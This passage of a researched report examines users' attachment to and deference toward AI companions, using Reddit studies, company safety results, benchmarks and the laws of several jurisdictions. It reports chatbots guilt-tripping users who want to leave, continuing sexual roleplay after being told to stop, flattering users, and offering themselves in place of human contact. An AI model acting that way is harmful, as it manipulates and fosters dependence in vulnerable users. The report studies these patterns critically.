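There is reason to be careful with these stories, because members know that outsiders think them lonely or desperate, and "I wasn't looking for this" is a more dignified way to begin than "I couldn't find anyone". Human couples tell stories of this kind too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the stories help members present themselves as rational people who fell in love by chance. The drift is probably real for many of them, since the *Raine* complaint describes something similar and Anthropic saw coaching conversations turn into companionship, but this evidence doesn't show how often it happens.

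### What members say they gain and lose

The table shows the gains and losses that came up most often, as shares of all posts.

| Gain | Posts | Loss or worry | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Support at any hour | 11.9% | Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% | Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
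| Better mental health | 6.2% | Manipulation by companies | 2.3% |
| Better understanding of oneself | 6.0% | Damage to ties with family or friends | 2.1% |

Overall, 25.4% of posts describe a clear net benefit to the user's life and 3.0% describe a clear net harm. But these are the posts that members liked best on a forum that welcomes happy stories, and users who deleted their AI boyfriend in disgust have little reason to stay and write about it.

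Posts that don't mention harm are also easy to misread. They make up 71% of the sample, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues at one point describe them as reporting no negative effects. But a woman who posts a picture of herself and her AI husband on a beach hasn't said whether the relationship affects her sleep, for example. Similarly, their figure of 72.1% for single users includes everyone who did not mention a human partner. When the researchers ran a second language model over the same posts, it agreed only moderately with the first, so the smaller percentages could easily be off by a good deal.

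Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, studied 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. He searched mainly for the language of relationships and attachment, but only 45% of the posts were about the user's own relationship with a bot. Posts about bots in general mostly contained no emotional language from the user. Researchers who treat every post on these forums as an account of love will therefore get misleading results.

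The individual accounts are more useful than the percentages for telling attachment from co-dependency. One member, who has borderline personality disorder, finds people exhausting because she is always looking for signs that they hate her. She finds it restful to talk to her companion, Solin, and says it leaves her with more energy for her human friends. "Solin isn't my life, and I could technically live without him," she writes. This is close to what attachment theorists call a secure base, and she shows no sign of co-dependency.

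Another member felt real panic at the thought of losing a companion: "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care." Both people are attached, and a classifier that counted loving words might give them the same score. But only the second person's post gives a reason to ask about dependence, and we can't tell from it whether the user's self-worth is involved.

### Teenagers who found it hard to leave

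The most detailed evidence on teenagers comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a September 2026 study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to pick out those that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. They sorted the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors, into 53 topics.

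Nobody checked the writers' ages. The model inferred them from clues such as exams, parents and stated ages, so a few of the writers counted as teenagers may be older. The researchers also searched specifically for problems, so the number they found doesn't show how common these problems are among teenagers in general.

The accounts often begin with the comfort of a chatbot that is available when friends are asleep, requires no appointment or parent's permission, and involves no real person who might judge. Some of the teenagers used it to try out pronouns, and one practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Others began to compare people with the chatbot. One wrote that it gave them most of what they wanted and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

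At a later stage, users describe giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One kept choosing the chatbot even when exams were near. Another did well in several hard classes, so their school would have seen nothing wrong, but they took no pleasure in it because they had been thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

Namvarpour and colleagues put this progression together from thousands of different people's posts. They did not follow any one teenager from comfort to dependence, so they can't show how many who start with comfort go further. The teenager with the crush seems to have moved in the opposite direction.

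Several things made it hard to stop:

- **Guilt.** Some characters acted upset when the user said they would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, while knowing perfectly well that it wasn't real.
- **Money.** One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.
- **Reliance on the service to stay calm.** Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down.
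- **Shared history.** Users copied old conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement platform rather than wait for access to return.

The guilt is the caregiving that De Freitas describes. These users had not mistaken the chatbot for a person, so their guilt doesn't fit well with the idea that people get into trouble because they make that mistake.

An earlier study of teenagers' posts about Character.AI, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), found that many of them already knew they had a problem and wanted to change. They did not know how, and often posted for that reason.

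The chatbots also did not always keep the roles that users gave them. One user set up a character as a parent, and it kept making the relationship sexual. Others told a character to stop, and it continued. A description of how the user sees the relationship would not show that the chatbot was playing a different role from the one the user wanted.

Removing access altogether also has drawbacks. One teenager said an app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing the rest.

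### When a company changes or withdraws an AI

Users occasionally lose a chatbot for reasons unrelated to them, which provides a rough natural test of attachment. Someone who only wants good answers should be content with a replacement that gives better ones, but a cleverer replacement doesn't console someone who was attached to that particular companion.

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to intense grief, and some tried to re-create their companion on another app. The indifferent users had used a product built for romance or friendship but, judging by their reaction to its closure, were not much attached to it.

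An update can have the same effect as a closure. After Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old version and think less of the new one. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments. This is better evidence than users' posts alone, since angry customers might have written of death and betrayal simply because they had lost a feature they paid for.

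The largest test came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, one member described the week without her companion as "crushing" and said the day it came back was among the best of her life. Another had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for a subscription. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected were about coping with updates and loss, though this must be partly because their collection ended in the month of the change.

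Not everyone who complained was attached, since people who had built their work around GPT-4o also had reason to be annoyed. What users do next is better evidence of attachment. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI saved diaries and style descriptions so they could bring the same companion back on a new model. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues thought they could rebuild their character on another service, but that it would not be the same companion. This is very close to Ainsworth's requirement that nobody else can take the other's place.

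Grief of this kind is painful and shows that a bond existed, but it does not show that the bond was harmful beforehand, any more than mourning a friend shows that the friendship was a mistake. The case of the member who applied for the 13-hour shift is more worrying, because the attachment had started to determine how they spent their time and money.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and said that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. They will have included people who were in love with the model, and probably also people who just liked how it wrote emails.

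## How AI companies and laws apply the distinction

A user who defers too readily needs different replies from one who has become too attached. A taxpayer who copies a chatbot's figure for a deduction needs to know which year it comes from, how likely it is to be out of date and where to find the official rule. Friendliness won't help and may do harm, since people in Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's.

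Users should decide questions that depend on their own values. If someone asks whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot can report which species live there and ask how much those species matter to them. Doing this with the tax question would be silly, because the threshold does not depend on the user's values.

Caveats and citations do little to help someone who talks to an AI companion every evening and has stopped calling friends. It helps more if the companion stays warm, shows interest in those friends, and doesn't claim to understand the user in a way nobody else can. A cold reply could make things worse, because an attached user may take it as rejection.

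Some users need both kinds of help, and the two can conflict. If a woman loves her AI husband and also trusts its advice about her medication, the warmth that spares her feelings may make her less likely to check that advice. A chatbot in that position should be especially clear about what it doesn't know.

### How OpenAI defines and scores emotional reliance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as attachment that crowds out the rest of a user's life, so ChatGPT shouldn't intervene when a user is content and has plenty of friends.

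OpenAI gives an example of how it wants ChatGPT to reply when a user says they prefer talking to AIs over people. ChatGPT says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations, but that it is there to add to what people give the user, not replace it. It mentions that people can surprise and challenge the user, and asks what makes talking to an AI feel easier.

OpenAI reported three results for the version of GPT-5 that it launched on October 3, 2025.

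| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 15 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' judgements of replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 15 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The automated result is by far the most impressive, with failures falling from 50% to 3%, but it measures compliance with OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model grades the answers, checking for content that the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence disallow. The clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor, GPT-4o, so the 42% reduction they found can't confirm or contradict the automated score. The reduction also doesn't show how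 many bad answers remained. If GPT-4o had given undesired answers half the time, the new model would still have done so 29% of the time.

The clinicians often disagreed, giving the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. Two people approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. So the clinicians may have agreed only slightly more often than chance, depending on how many replies they approved. Professionals have no settled view of the right reply, so a score of 97% doesn't show that ChatGPT matches one.

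### Results from 2026

OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In the newer tests, a language model plays a difficult user in a long conversation and adapts to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes the two as largely comparable and saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users.

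Both percentages count messages, so they understate how often a user would see a failure in a long conversation. If each message independently had a 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one violation about 55% of the time. At a 1.1% chance, it would contain one about 20% of the time. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both estimates. The percentages also don't describe ordinary chats, because OpenAI chose the scenarios for having been handled badly by earlier models.

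OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. It trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on a separate test of emotional reliance among teenagers, with no statistically significant change from earlier versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the long conversations and the teenage test. It also sets a rule for users of every age that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its earlier models on user well-being, a broader category.

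These scores share a weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health tests check only whether a reply violated the policy, although the important question is whether it helped or harmed the user. A chatbot that responded to every lonely user by politely suggesting they join a club might score very well without helping any of them.

The emotional reliance tests also concern attachment, so they reveal little about deference. The nearest measure in the GPT-5.6 card is accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones, so deferring to it is justified more often. But a user who sees fewer mistakes may stop looking for them, and an error rate doesn't show whether the model warns people when its answer is unreliable.

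### What the companies' own rules say about reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI made explicit in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The document's instructions to express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy bear more on deference. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" matters because someone has to decide which time benefits the user.

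Anthropic addresses that problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, the same help may be a disservice. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

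The constitution treats trust in Claude's answers separately. People can reasonably trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to Lee and See's account of appropriate reliance on autopilots.

The reflection test is useful because it applies to both deference and attachment without treating either as a fault. An analyst passes if she would happily let a chatbot do her arithmetic indefinitely, and so does a widower who has thought about his evening chats and values them. The teenagers who posted on Reddit that they wanted to stop would fail by their own account.

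The test is harder to apply in the middle of a conversation, because Claude has to guess from a few messages what a person would endorse, and people seldom say. The relationship itself may have changed what they would endorse, as Kirk and colleagues warn. A better test would also consider what the person wanted before they started using the companion, though a chatbot will rarely know that.

### Benchmarks of companion-like behaviour

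Outside researchers have built tests that don't depend on a company's own policy. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours and classifies models' replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a design code with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under its three principles, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect intimacy between people, and not prolong conversations at the user's expense. Their benchmark tests nine specific requirements, including bans on invented personal experiences, unsolicited flattery and tactics to bring users back.

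One of the nine forbids "deference", by which Huang and colleagues mean a chatbot giving way to the user. This is the reverse of a user deferring to a chatbot, and closer to sycophancy.

The researchers took real opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and rewrote others to make violations more likely. This gave them 969 messages and 3,147 checks of whether a reply broke a requirement. They kept a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so the results reflect how models handle awkward messages, not how often they break requirements in general.

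Grok-4.7 broke the code in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. The open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen stayed around 60%. Greater intelligence does not seem to fix the problem, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are stronger general models than Grok-4.7 but did worse, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no real difference. Still, xAI's Grok models went from the worst rate to the best in 19 months, so progress can be fast.

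The 26 models most often failed by not disclosing that they were AI when a user seemed to treat them as a person, and by offering themselves in place of human comfort. The violation rate was 63% for each. Even Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was AI in 53.1% of the relevant checks.

A violation of Huang and colleagues' code is not evidence that anyone was hurt. They acknowledge that the code reflects values not everyone shares, and they let an informed adult override it, for example by asking for roleplay. They agree with OpenAI that a chatbot shouldn't replace people, but disagree about how much feeling it may express while encouraging the user to turn to other people. Their code forbids a chatbot to present itself as having emotions, so the sample reply in which ChatGPT is "really glad" would probably fail, and the reply's closing question might count as a way of keeping the user talking.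 But many people would find the reply rather chilly without these touches.

### Patterns that build over weeks

Testing only a model's first reply can miss problems that appear later in the conversation. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT had originally followed the code in its first reply but broken it later. Grok-4.7's violation rate rose to 20.1%, partly because it now had several replies in which it could break each requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, which had ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages, fell to 11th and 14th because they became much more casual and flattering as the conversations continued.

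Axios reports that the company Mpathic tested leading chatbots and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when risks were subtle or developed over a long conversation.

A five-turn conversation is much shorter than five weeks of use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Over six months, they conducted interviews and focus groups and had participants keep a four-week diary. Most participants had first used the assistants for work, study or planning, and gradually began discussing personal troubles. One did not remember how this began and noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

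Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety checks made one turn at a time are designed for acute harm and miss reliance that deepens with repeated use, validation that gradually makes a user more fixed in their view of a situation, and the upset that follows a model update.

Longer simulations help, but they cannot show whether a real person is neglecting friends or losing sleep. Neither *EUDAIMONIA* nor *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) covers long-term use. The latter is a benchmark of emotional companionship based on attachment theory, and it does not measure dependence. A company would have to follow real people over time to find these patterns.

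### What the laws turn on

Legislators have to decide which chatbots to regulate before anyone knows how people will use them. California, New York and China do this in different ways.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, classifies chatbots mainly by what they can do. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. ChatGPT can do much more than the exempt bots and is used for more, so a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users probably falls under the law even if its maker never calls it a companion.

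New York's law, in force since November 2025, depends more on how a system is designed. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. On its wording, a system must have all three features. The law also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of an assistant can argue that its product is exempt even if many users fall in love with it. That argument is weaker if the assistant regularly asks people how they feel, as ChatGPT does in OpenAI's sample reply.

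China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Unlike the American laws, the draft makes some of a provider's duties depend on the user's behaviour. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent users are, and step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not make replacing human contact a design goal.

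| Rules | What brings a chatbot under them | Does the user's behaviour matter? | A general-purpose assistant used as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Its capability | Mainly if the user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Probably covered |
| New York | Its design | Mainly if the user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Uncertain, because of the three features and the exemption |
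| China, 2025 draft | A human-like personality and emotional interaction | Yes, signs of dependence create duties | Probably covered where it interacts emotionally |

Neither American state's law depends on whether a particular user is attached to the chatbot. In California, the same rules apply to ChatGPT whether a user makes spreadsheets with it or considers it her husband. This approach is crude, but it means the company doesn't have to judge users' feelings.

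The duties are modest. Both states require companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California requires this notice for adults only where a reasonable person would be misled. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires reminders every three hours to take a break.

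Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human helps those who think it is, but many attached users, like the teenager who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot's feelings, already know it isn't. In the experiment on sycophancy warnings, labelling a chatbot only as an AI did not measurably change its influence. The suicide protocols seem more useful, since they apply whatever the user believes about the chatbot.

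All three sets of rules mainly address attachment. Judging by its title, the Saving Human Connection Act, a Nebraska bill introduced in January 2026, does too. None of the duties described here would have done much to help the man who replaced his salt with bromide. People harmed by deferring to a chatbot must rely mostly on general law, as the families and the pastor suing OpenAI are doing.

### Objections to intervening

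Some of these measures require no judgement about individual users. A chatbot can state its uncertainty to everyone and let everyone say goodbye without making them feel guilty. Users who were never at risk lose almost nothing from these measures. The objections are much stronger when a company tries to identify overly attached users and treat them differently.

False alarms are the most obvious difficulty, because when a pattern is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector is good. Companies can also misjudge a user's age. OpenAI applies its stricter rules to people it believes are under 18, so an adult who writes like a teenager could lose access to romantic roleplay that is allowed for adults.

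A correct flag may still lead to an unhelpful response. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study described long waits for therapy, lost insurance and friends they didn't want to burden. One had tried an online therapy service but could not afford even its reduced rate. Another wanted a person to talk to but had no one. Such a person learns nothing new from being told that they deserve human connection. Vecchione and colleagues point out that apparent overreliance may reflect the failure or absence of other support.

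This is a good argument against cutting people off, but not against all intervention. The same participants reported dependency and one-sided validation, and some kept using chatbots even though they knew the risks. A person with nowhere else to go has even more reason to want a chatbot that doesn't flatter them or encourage them to stay longer than they meant to. Vecchione and colleagues therefore criticize the products' design and commercial incentives, not the users.

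Privacy is harder to reconcile with safety. To notice that someone has withdrawn from their friends over two months, a company has to connect two months of conversations, which may cover their health, marriage and family relationships. China's draft would require providers to assess dependence while protecting personal information, but a thorough assessment is difficult to do without putting that information at risk. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, which it tests on self-harm and violence. Extending it to attachment would mean monitoring far more people for a much less certain danger. Vecchione and colleagues found that users expected privacy that the law didn't give them. Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it was assessing them, including people who had benefited from confiding in it.

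The last objection is that an intervention can cause the distress it is meant to prevent. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. The change might be a small improvement for someone asking about tax. But a user who has spent months with one model may confide something painful and then find that their partner suddenly sounds like somebody else. The Replika users who mourned after an update reacted to much the same experience.

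A company could reduce that distress by announcing changes in advance and making them gradually. It could also keep the companion's name, memory and manner, and change only what it claims about the relationship. Someone who has heard "I'm the only one who understands you" every night for a year will probably notice when it stops, but they will still have the companion.
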